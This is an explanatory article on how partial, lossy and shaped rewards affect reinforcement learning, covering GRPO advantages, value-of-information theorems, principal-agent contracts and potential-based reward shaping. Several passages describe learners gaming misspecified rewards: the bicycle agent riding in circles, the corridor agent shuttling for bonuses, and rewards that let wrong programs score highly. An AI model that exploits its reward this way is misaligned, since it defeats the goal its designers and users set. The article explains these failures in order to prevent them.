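# When extra feedback helps or hurts: partial and lossy signals versus scalar rewards in reinforcement learning and optimisation

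## Rewards, partial signals and how a learner uses them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward that scores what it did, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models. The reward usually contains much less information than the record of what happened. Giving the learner more of that record often speeds up learning, but it can also lead to behaviour nobody intended.

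Suppose a language model writes a program that passes seven of ten tests. The learner might receive only the word "fail", a score of 7 out of 10, a list saying that tests 3, 6 and 9 failed, or the full error log. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) print a log of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It shows a division by zero at line 73, followed by the input that caused the crash. A person repairing the program would always choose the log, but its value to a learning algorithm depends on what the algorithm does with it.

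### The basic vocabulary

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its introductory course on reinforcement learning, gives the standard definitions. At each step the learner observes a state, which describes its situation, and follows a rule called the policy to pick an action. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. A rollout is one complete attempt, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a rollout is a whole answer.

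Many versions of the return multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.35. OpenAI gives two reasons for discounting: a reward now is better than the same reward later, and the sum of rewards stays finite when a task never ends.

A sparse reward is rarely informative. In language-model training, it is usually zero at every step until the end, when the final answer gets a single score, often just right or wrong (*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, 2026). A dense reward differs across most attempts or steps. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a sparse binary reward, which is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and a dense pass-rate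 reward, which is the share of tests the program passes. A program that fails three of ten tests gets 0 under the binary reward and 0.7 under the pass-rate reward.

How sparse a reward is depends on the model as well as the reward. The same pass-or-fail score is informative for a model that solves the problem half the time but provides almost no information for one that solves it once in a thousand tries. A dense reward isn't necessarily useful, either. A reward for the number of characters in a program would differ on almost every attempt but teach the model nothing about programming.

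### From a reward to a change in the policy

Policy gradient methods turn rewards into learning by one rule: raise the log-probability of a rollout in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better it scored than some baseline. In symbols, for a rollout τ and a policy π with parameters θ,

change in θ ∝ A(τ) · ∇ log π(τ)

Here A(τ) is the advantage, and ∇ log π(τ) is the direction to move the parameters to make rollout τ more likely. The update makes the rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The learner averages the product of these two terms over many rollouts before each step.

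OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same course, derives the rule from the goal of maximising expected return. The probability of a rollout depends on both the policy and the environment, but only the policy's part contains θ. So the learner never has to differentiate the reward or know how the environment produced it. Rewards can therefore come from almost anywhere, including test suites, game scores and another model's ratings, as long as they are numbers.

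A well-chosen baseline, such as the average return from the current state, makes the update estimated from a limited number of rollouts much less noisy. Subtracting any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the update's expected direction unchanged, because action probabilities must sum to one and pushing every possible action up with the same weight therefore cancels out on average.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, gets its baseline by sampling several rollouts for the same prompt and comparing them with one another. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a cheaper alternative to training a second network to predict returns. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

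A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A wrong answer with nine sound steps and one mistake therefore gets a negative advantage on all ten steps.

If four rollouts have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so the success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or about 0.43. Dividing by it gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. This calculation uses the population standard deviation, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, and gets 1.5 and −0.5. The choice only rescales the update. In a group of two, the population version gives +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, however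 slightly.

Because the GRPO formula ignores the size of reward differences, partial scores can have a large effect. Suppose all four programs are wrong, but they pass 7, 6, 6 and 6 of the ten tests. The pass-rate rewards are 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the formula gives an advantage of 1.73 to the first program and −0.58 to each of the others. These are the same advantages as in the group with one correct program, so one additional passed test has the same weight as a full solution.

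Reinforce leave-one-out (RLOO), which Li and colleagues also study, does not behave this way. It subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts and does not divide by anything. The group with one real success gets advantages of 1 and −0.33, while the group with 7, 6, 6 and 6 passes gets 0.1 and −0.03. Relative to a real success, the same partial signal is ten times weaker under RLOO than under GRPO. Whether a small difference in partial credit should count as much as it does under GRPO depends on whether the difference is meaningful, which the formula does not take into account.

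### Why a group of equal rewards teaches nothing

If all four programs get 0, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0, so the advantage is 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard implementations in setting it to zero. Other implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which also gives zero. There is then no reward-driven update, and the same is true when all four programs are correct.

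Koyluoglu shows that if the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G rollouts comes out all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight rollouts, that probability is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1, and 92% when p is 0.01. Real training sets contain many prompts at the extremes. Before training on a pool of 37,970 maths prompts, the small model Qwen3-1.7B got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of them. Uniform sampling from that pool would use about half of its computation on rollouts from which the model learns nothing.

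The policy can still change on such prompts if the training objective contains something besides the reward, often a KL penalty, which penalises drifting away from a fixed reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this by training only on 190 maths problems that a small model had got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

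The same arithmetic applies to any addition to the reward. A bonus of 0.2 for every program that compiles does nothing if all four compile, because subtracting the mean removes it. An extra reward affects the update only when it differs between rollouts in a group. Partial credit is attractive mainly because it can give different scores to four programs that are all wrong. It is also riskiest in such a group, because it determines the whole update and the main reward cannot correct it.

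### Partial and lossy feedback

Lossy feedback summarises or distorts a fuller record, so part of the record cannot be recovered. The score "7 of 10" is lossy because 120 sets of three failed tests all produce it. "Fail" is lossier because it fits 1,023 of the 1,024 possible patterns of passes and failures. The list of failed tests preserves the pattern but not the reasons for the failures. Hübotter and colleagues call the scalar reward an "information bottleneck" and argue that it holds back training on code and mathematics more than reinforcement learning itself does.

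Partial feedback covers only some of what determines success. If users will run the program on an empty list but none of the ten tests does, even the complete error log is partial, although it isn't lossy, because it records the tests that ran in full. Feedback can also be lossy without being partial, as when an exhaustive test suite reports only pass or fail.

The two defects tend to affect learning differently. If a test suite is exhaustive, only correct programs get the top score, even when the results are compressed to one bit. The compression mainly slows learning, because the learner needs many more attempts to find out what works. With a thin suite, wrong programs can also get the top score, and further attempts against the same tests won't reveal what the tests miss. Distortion can make learning slower or less accurate. Random error in a judge's scores tends to average out over many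 rollouts, but a consistent bias towards long answers does not.

### Four places where an extra signal can enter

A designer can use the earlier message that tests 3, 6 and 9 failed in four main places: the reward, the training of shared parameters, the rule that selects candidates, and the text that a proposer reads. The choice strongly affects what can go wrong.

Adding the signal to the reward changes what the learner maximises. The new reward might be the pass-or-fail reward plus 0.1 for each passed test, or plus a bonus for short programs. Fully correct programs still score highest with the bonus for passed tests, so it does harm only if the policy settles on programs that pass most tests by a method that can never pass all of them. If the bonus for brevity is large enough, a short, incorrect program can score higher than any correct one. Further training then makes the results worse,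 because the policy gets better at maximising the wrong reward.

An auxiliary loss adds a second training objective for the same parameters and leaves the reward unchanged. For example, a network learning to write programs could also learn to predict which tests its program will fail. The total loss is the main loss plus λ times the auxiliary loss, where λ is a weight set by the designer, so each update combines two gradients. If the gradients roughly agree, the prediction task helps build features that the main task needs. If they conflict, they partly cancel, which usually slows learning or lowers the final score on the main task.

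The distinction between putting a signal in the reward and putting it in the loss is not perfectly sharp, because the KL penalty can go in either. Shao and colleagues explain that the older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss. This keeps GRPO's advantage calculation simple, but the penalty still shifts where training ends up because it acts on the policy's own choices. A loss that only trains a prediction affects behaviour less directly, through the parameters it shares with the policy.

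A signal can also guide selection without changing any parameters. A search procedure may generate fifty programs, keep the five with the highest pass rates and build the next fifty from those. This can discard good candidates. A program with the right algorithm and one misplaced index might pass only two tests and be dropped, while a program that can't be developed into a solution passes seven and is kept. Checking the finalists against the full requirement guards against choosing a bad program, but it doesn't recover the discarded candidates. Signals can also be used to select training data. Koyluoglu's method uses past rewards to choose prompts that are likely to produce mixed groups, and leaves the reward unchanged. On a maths task, it increased the gain from training from 4.1 to 5.4 percentage points.

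The last place to put feedback is the prompt of a proposer, a language model that reads feedback on earlier candidates and writes the next one. The prompt can include the whole error log, because the log doesn't have to be converted into a number. The proposer may use the log well, ignore it, or keep patching the failed program when starting over would have been better. Even when added text is useful, it is easy to overestimate how much it helps. *P^2O* (2026) reports on 559 maths problems that a model had got wrong in all six attempts. With additional instructions from an automatic prompt optimiser, the mean reward on those problems rose from 0 to 0.14, enough to give some of the groups a usable spread of rewards again. Six new attempts with the old prompt would probably have produced part of that rise, since the researchers had selected the problems because the model failed them.

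Training can build the effect of text feedback into a model's parameters, so the text need not stay in the prompt. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model makes a second attempt after reading a critique of its first, and is then trained to produce the improved answer without the critique. Hübotter and colleagues skip the second attempt. They recompute the probability of each token in the failed program with the error log in the prompt, then train the model to move towards those probabilities when the log is absent. A misleading message in the prompt can spoil the next candidate, but if training copies its effect into the parameters, it can affect answers to prompts that never contained it.

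## When extra information can and cannot hurt

An ideal decision-maker would never expect to do worse by seeing a free signal, such as the pass rate or the error log. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 paper, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Real learners can do worse with extra signals because they violate one or more of the proof's assumptions.

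### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

Suppose an agent must choose an action a, and its payoff u depends on facts it doesn't know. Without a signal, it picks the action with the highest expected payoff. With a signal s, it can pick a different action for each value of s. Good's result is that

Σ P(s) · max_a E[u(a) | s] ≥ max_a E[u(a)]

The left side is the expected payoff of seeing the signal before choosing, averaged over the signal's possible values. The right side is the expected payoff of choosing without it. The left side can't be smaller, because the informed agent can always ignore the signal and take the same action as the uninformed agent. It chooses differently only when the signal shows that another action has a higher expected payoff. If no value of the signal would change the choice, the signal doesn't increase the expected payoff.

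In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell compared signals with one another, whereas Good later compared a signal with no signal. Blackwell ranked one signal at least as high as another if every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with it, whatever the decision. He proved that this holds exactly when someone could produce the second signal from the first by summarising it or adding noise, without observing anything more. The second signal is then called a garbling of the first. "7 of 10" is a garbling of the list of failed tests, and "fail" is a garbling of "7 of 10", so an ideal programmer could never do better with "fail" than with the list. Many pairs of signals are unranked. For example, nobody can work out "7 of 10" from "test 3 failed" or the reverse, so which is more useful depends on the decision.

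### A signal that is right 70% of the time

A risky action gives a reward of +1 or −3 with equal probability, and a safe action gives 0. The risky action's average reward is −1, so an agent with no other information chooses the safe action.

Now the agent also gets a signal that is right 70% of the time. After a "good" signal, the risky action has a 70% chance of paying +1 and a 30% chance of paying −3, which averages −0.2. After a "bad" signal, the average is much lower. The ideal agent therefore takes the safe action in both cases and earns 0, as before. An agent that assumes the signal is always right takes the risky action after every "good" signal, which is half of all rounds. It loses 0.1 per round on average, so it does worse than it would have without the signal.

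The risky action breaks even when its chance of success is 75%, so the signal has to be more accurate than that before anyone should act on it:

| Accuracy of the signal | Ideal agent, per round | Agent that treats the signal as certain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 70% | 0 | −0.1 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reversing a random quarter of the 90% signal's values turns it into the 70% signal. This garbling lowers the ideal agent's reward by 0.3 per round and the credulous agent's by 0.4.

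An agent can lose even if it doesn't fully trust the signal. One that believes the signal is 76% accurate gambles just as often and loses the same 0.1. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives a similar example in which a small error is enough to cause a loss. The risky action pays 20 or −30, so it is worth taking only if the chance of success is above 60%. After a favourable signal the true chance is 56.25%, but the agent overreacts and believes it is 62.5%. It takes the action and loses about 1.7 per round on average, while an agent that updates correctly loses nothing. Any agent that overreacts in this way can lose an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the decision it faces.

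Underreacting is safer because an agent whose beliefs move only part of the way from the prior to the correct belief never does worse with a signal than with none, though it may miss opportunities. But it can do worse with a more detailed signal than with a coarser one. In Whitmeyer's example, a coarse signal puts the chance of success at either 0 or 75%, and a finer one splits the favourable case into 62.5% and 87.5%. All three favourable values justify the risky action, so an ideal agent earns 5 per round with either signal. An agent that moves only halfway from its 50% prior reads 62.5% as 56.25% and plays safe, so the finer signal lowers its earnings from 5 to about 4.6. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort the correct beliefs in a consistent way, exact Bayesian updating is the only one under which more information never hurts and every improvement in information helps in some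 decision.

### Which assumptions real learners break

Good's proof assumes that the agent knows how reliable the signal is, can ignore it, computes without using resources and keeps the same goal. It also assumes that receiving the signal doesn't itself change the payoffs, as learning the ending of a detective novel might. The web article *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" unless it is qualified in such ways. According to the philosopher Wheeler, the traditional reply is that every apparent exception involves a hidden drawback to learning. This reply protects the theorem, but many training methods have such drawbacks built in, so extra information can still hurt when training a model.

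A policy gradient learner can't ignore a term in its reward. If the designer adds a bonus b to the task reward r, the learner optimises r + b, and no step in the algorithm checks how well b predicts r.

In the gambling example, suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for taking the risky action after a "good" signal. The action's average score after that signal rises from −0.2 to 0.3, above the safe action's 0. The learner therefore learns to gamble after every "good" signal and loses 0.1 of real payoff per round, as the credulous agent does. Any bonus above 0.2 has this effect, and longer training makes the gambling more consistent.

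If the designer instead shows the signal to the policy as an input and leaves the reward alone, the same algorithm should learn to play safe. It will gamble after some "good" signals early on, find that those gambles lose 0.2 on average, and stop. The policy can learn to ignore an input but not a reward, which is a strong reason to ask whether a signal could be an input before adding it to the reward.

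An auxiliary loss breaks the assumptions less directly. Learning to predict failed tests uses capacity and training time that the main task may need, and the learner can't ignore the extra loss.

A search procedure that keeps only the programs with the highest pass rates makes the same mistake as the credulous agent. It treats the pass rate as a perfectly reliable guide to which programs are worth developing.

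A proposer that reads an error log comes closest to the ideal agent, because it can ignore the log and the log doesn't change its goal. But it may give the log too much or too little weight, and reading a long log takes computation.

### What employers should pay for

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies a similar problem in which the learner is a person. An employer (the principal) sees a worker's (the agent's) output but not their effort. The employer may also see a second measure, such as a supervisor's report, and must decide whether pay should depend on it.

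In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) proved that a second measure is worth using if and only if it carries information about effort that output doesn't. Economists call this the informativeness principle. It holds however noisy the measure is, provided the measure costs nothing to collect and use. In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman maintains a machine that can also break down because of a part outside the repairman's control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the repairman should be paid more after a failure of that part. This gives the same incentive to work while exposing the repairman to less bad luck.

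Some measures add no useful information, as in the example of burglary insurance in Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. If a policyholder's precautions affect only whether a burglary happens, the size of the loss gives no further evidence about those precautions. The policyholder should then pay a fixed sum after any burglary, and the insurer should pay the rest.

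The 1979 result that every informative measure is worth rewarding assumes that the employer can choose any pay rule. Holmström notes that an informative measure may not help if the employer considers only a simple class of rules, such as linear ones. The most common way of combining rewards in reinforcement learning, r plus a fixed weight times b, is a linear rule, so adding b may not help even if b is informative.

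The 1979 model also has only one kind of effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. Its leading example is paying teachers according to test scores. This may make them work harder, but it also draws effort away from encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover.

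In their model, whether to pay for the measured task at all depends on the sign of

B₁ − k · B₂

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of the same amount of effort on the unmeasured task, and k is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an hour of test preparation is worth 1, an hour of other teaching is worth 2, and each extra hour of preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching. The expression is then 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the best bonus for test scores is zero. If preparing for the test makes other teaching easier, k is negative and the best bonus is larger than it would be for test preparation alone.

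Holmström and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even when the worker doesn't mind risk. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes over details. Speed and care compete for the builder's attention, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. Any bonus for finishing early then moves all the builder's attention to speed. With a fixed wage, the builder is willing to do a moderate amount of work and to divide it as the homeowner asks.

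A measure can also reward effort that has no value. In a simple model from Holmström's lecture, measured output is the sum of real work and manipulation, and the employer benefits only from the real work. If each activity costs the worker half the square of the effort spent on it, a bonus of α per unit of measured output leads the worker to put α of effort into each. The net gain, which is the real work minus the cost of both activities, is α − α². It peaks at 0.25 when α is one half and falls to zero when α is 1, because the cost of manipulation then cancels the net gain from real work. Holmström cites Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without the customers' knowledge, and the Atlanta school system, where an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools.

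Learning algorithms don't get tired or fear risk, but their tasks still compete because the probabilities a policy gives to its possible answers must sum to one. Making one kind of program more likely therefore makes others less likely. Muted rewards carry over less well from workers to algorithms. A fixed wage works for the builder because the builder does some useful work without any incentive. A language model already trained on a large body of text also has useful behaviour before reinforcement learning begins, and a weak bonus may leave it mostly intact. A robot controller that starts from random movements has no comparable behaviour to preserve, and it may learn nothing without some incentive.

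### The price of a sparse reward

Designers accept these risks because learning from a sparse reward can be extremely slow. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but not temporal reward sparsity drives slow policy learning*, distinguish two ways a reward can be sparse. It is spatially sparse if few actions earn a high reward, and temporally sparse if it arrives only after a long series of actions. Rewards in most games are temporally sparse, since the player learns only at the end whether it has won.

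Their model is simple enough to solve with equations. A learner moves through D-dimensional space by choosing a velocity at each of M time steps. Its reward is high only if it finishes close to a target, minus a small penalty for fast movement. The learner adds noise to its movements and learns by the basic policy gradient rule. Shrinking the target makes the reward spatially sparse, and adding time steps makes it temporally sparse.

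When the learner's average endpoint is near the target, many attempts earn some reward and the error shrinks quickly. When it is far away, almost every attempt earns almost nothing, so the average update is tiny. For a fixed number of dimensions, the time needed to learn from a distant start is roughly proportional to

e^(d²/2) / d²

where d is the initial distance from the target, measured in units of the target's effective radius. The effective radius includes the random variation in the learner's movements, because wider variation produces more lucky hits. Moving the start from four radii away to six multiplies the learning time by almost 10,000. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

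The number of time steps has almost no effect on this delay, as long as taking more steps doesn't make the initial endpoints more spread out. Simulations in one and two dimensions, with 500 random seeds, matched this result. Late reward does less harm. The learner first learns to reach the target, often by a crooked path, then straightens the path. The reward for hitting the target corrects the endpoint quickly, but only the weak penalty on speed favours a straight path, so straightening takes longer, although its errors still shrink exponentially.

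If this holds more widely, a signal that directs a learner towards a small target helps far more than one that only delivers the same reward earlier. That would be a reason to favour partial credit that rises as a program gets closer to working, and to doubt that step-level rewards help mainly by arriving sooner.

However, the model leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. Its equations follow the average update over a very large number of attempts, so they omit the sampling noise that makes it hard to tell which of a thousand actions mattered. Each time step has its own parameters, and the learner chooses all its movements before it sees any result. Vastola and Rajan expect other factors to matter in realistic settings. The exponential slowdown for a small, distant target is the more convincing half of their result, because it comes from attempts that earn almost no reward, and sampling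 noise would only make it worse.

Changing the amount of random variation can also prevent the exponential delay. Vastola and Rajan calculate the best amount at each stage of learning. With it, learning time grows with the cube of the initial distance, so increasing that distance from four radii to six makes learning take only about three and a half times as long. But the formula for this amount includes the target's direction, which the learner doesn't know at the start. In a different version of the task, the target's position depends on features that change from one attempt to the next. If the features vary enough, the learner's response to them temporarily becomes more erratic, which produces more hits and again avoids the exponential delay without any additional signal.

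### How a rough guide shortens the search

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves how much an approximate guide can reduce exploration. The analysis starts from UCBVI, an algorithm that keeps an optimistic estimate of the return available from each state and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. This optimism makes UCBVI explore, but it may have to visit every part of the environment before it can rule any out.

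Their version also receives an estimate Ṽ of the best return available from each state, and a number β large enough that the true best return never exceeds β · Ṽ. The algorithm makes the exploration bonus smaller where Ṽ is low and caps its optimistic estimates at β · Ṽ. If the cap shows that an action can't match the best alternative, the algorithm soon stops taking it, and so stops visiting states it could reach only through such actions.

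The standard measure of cost here is regret, the total return that the learner gives up compared with the best policy while it learns. Gupta and colleagues show that regret over T attempts has an upper bound of roughly

(a term that grows with log T) + (UCBVI's bound on the states that remain)

The second term grows with √T, so it dominates in the long run. It also grows with the square root of the number of remaining states, so ruling out half of them cuts it by about 29%.

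Their maze simulations show why the same guide can help a lot in one task and very little in another. In one maze, the learner starts in the middle of a long corridor, with the goal to the left and many irrelevant states to the right. Ordinary UCBVI explores both sides, while the guided version soon abandons the right and learns much faster. In a single corridor that leads only to the goal, there is little to rule out, so the gain is much smaller.

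The guide's accuracy matters too. Gupta and colleagues made imperfect guides by multiplying the true values by random factors, with β setting the range. Guides with β at 1.2 and 1.5 performed about equally well, but very inaccurate ones slowed learning. The slowdown was greater in the corridors, where only a few paths reach the goal, than in an open grid with many routes.

This method avoids the worst failures of an added reward because it nearly meets Good's assumptions. The exploration bonus fades as the learner gains experience, so the goal stays the same, and β sets how far the algorithm relies on the guide. The guarantee requires β to be large enough. Suppose the best return from a state is 1, the guide's estimate is 0.4, and the designer sets β to 1.5. The cap is then 0.6, so the learner may settle permanently for another route worth 0.7. Setting β to 2.5 or more removes the error,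 but the looser caps also rule out fewer bad routes. When the right β is unknown, the algorithm can try several values and favour those that earn higher returns. In the simulations this worked about as well as knowing β in advance, except when the guide was very inaccurate.

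## Shaping rewards and the potential-based rule

A shaping reward is a reward that a designer adds to the task's own reward to guide learning. The standard example of a bad one comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The agent earned a reward on part of each circle and no penalty on the rest, so it got more reward by circling than by reaching the goal.

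### The same mistake in a corridor

A three-cell corridor is enough to reproduce the problem. The agent starts in S and can step to the middle cell, M. From M it can step back to S or on to the goal, G, where the attempt ends. Reaching G gives a reward of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going straight to G gives a discounted return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while moving back and forth between S and M forever gives 0.

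Now the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step closer to G. Walking to the goal earns 3 on the first step and 13 on the second, for a discounted total of 3 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.7. Shuttling earns 3 on every other step, for a discounted total of 3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

An obvious repair is to subtract 3 for each step back. Shuttling then earns 3 − 2.7 + 2.43 − …, or about 1.6 in total. Reaching the goal is now the better choice here, but shuttling still earns a positive return without making progress, because each penalty arrives one step after the matching bonus and so is discounted slightly more.

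Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that closes this gap. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state s and pays the agent the discounted change:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose Φ is 3 at M and 0 at S and G. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the reward for stepping from S to M and subtracts 3 from the reward for leaving M in either direction. The walk to the goal has a total discounted reward of 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9, and a round trip has a total of 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0. Both totals are the same as without shaping.

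| Extra reward | Walking to the goal | Shuttling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| +3 for each step closer | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| +3 for each step closer, −3 for each step back | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 Φ(next) − Φ(current) | 9 | 0 |

### Why the potentials cancel

Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

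The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every potential in the middle of the path. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and after N steps only its two ends are left:

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that this also protects near-optimal policies, since one that falls 2% short of the best return in the shaped task falls short by the same number of points in the original. Single steps around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes,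 but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping.

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form always preserves the set of optimal policies. They also proved that the form is necessary, in the sense that any other shaping reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows something more about the task. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, a bonus of 2 for each step closer isn't potential-based, but going to the goal still earns more than looping, 12.8 against 10.5. Looping earns more only when the bonus exceeds about 2.7. A designer who can do this calculation doesn't need the theorem, but in most real tasks nobody can list the loops in advance.

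According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus published a version of the positive result in 1975, and the converse assumes no restrictions on how actions lead from one state to another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one particular task. This set is larger than the set of changes that preserve optimal policies in every task.

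### What happens when an attempt ends

Most training attempts end, and then the term γ^N Φ(s_N) doesn't vanish. It depends on the final state, which the agent's actions help determine, so it can change the best policy.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second. The exit with no reward therefore has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 for the first exit and 109 for the second.

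Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends, even the goal, which a designer would naturally give the highest potential. The final drop to zero takes back the shaping reward the agent collected earlier in the attempt, so shaping doesn't favour some attempts over others. The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an attempt short. The state the agent is in when time runs out must count as having zero potential for that attempt, although it can keep its usual potential in others.

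Suppose Φ(M) in the corridor is 20, training stops every attempt after three steps, and the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero. An agent that steps to M, back to S and to M again finishes with 0.9³ × 20, or about 14.6 points, which is more than the 9 points for reaching the goal.

When language models are trained with GRPO without discounting, a potential-based reward that meets the zero-ending condition adds the same amount, −Φ(prompt), to the total reward of every rollout in a group. This amount cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to separate steps. A bonus of 0.1 for each passed test does change the update, because it acts like a final potential that never drops to zero. It therefore violates the zero-ending condition, and the theorem does not rule out side effects.

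### A safe potential can still slow learning

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how long a learner takes to find it. Eric Wiewiora clarified the difference in 2003 by showing how a fixed potential affects a learner that keeps a table of Q-values. A Q-value estimates the return from taking an action in a given state and acting well afterwards. After each step, the learner moves the relevant Q-value towards the reward it received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state.

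Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards and starts with all Q-values at zero, while the other receives no shaping but starts each Q-value at Φ(s). Given the same experience, their Q-values for a state s always differ by Φ(s). In the corridor, the shaped learner's first step from S to M has a target of 2.7 because of the shaping reward. The unshaped learner has the same target because its Q-values at M start at 3, and 0.9 × 3 is 2.7.

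Since Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, the two learners also choose the same actions under any rule that depends only on the differences between Q-values. One such rule is ε-greedy selection, which usually picks the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally picks at random. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks. Where it holds, a fixed potential is only a first guess at each state's value, which the learner eventually corrects from experience.

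A bad first guess can take a long time to correct. Suppose the designer sets Φ(M) to −20 and the agent can also wait in S. Walking to the goal still earns 9 in total, as −18 on the first step and a discounted 27 on the second. But a learner that tries the first step sees a large penalty, while waiting brings none. It will then avoid M except when it explores at random, and it may need many such visits to learn that going through M leads to the goal. It therefore learns more slowly than it would without shaping, even though the optimal policy is unchanged.

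At the other extreme, Ng and colleagues suggested using the best achievable return from each state, V*(s), as its potential. In the corridor, V* is 9 at S, 10 at M and 0 at G. Both steps towards the goal then have a shaped reward of exactly 0, while stepping back from M has 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) proved that, in general, the best actions get an expected shaped reward of zero and all others get a negative one, so the learner no longer has to wait for distant consequences. But knowing V* means having already solved the task, so Zou and colleagues trained a network to estimate it from a set of similar tasks.

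Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the learner's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V* as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. With initial Q-values of 0, the agent soon found the goal. With initial values of 1 or −1, it hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps. At 1, every untried action looks better than the correct one, so the agent has to try them all, often repeatedly. At −1, a wrong action with a small penalty can look better than untried actions, so the agent keeps choosing it.

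Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state in which the attempt doesn't end. The constant b / (γ − 1) changes the reward for each ordinary step by b, without changing which states the potential favours. To make good steps raise the initial Q-value and bad steps lower it, they choose

b = (1 − γ) · (initial Q-value) − (usual reward per step)

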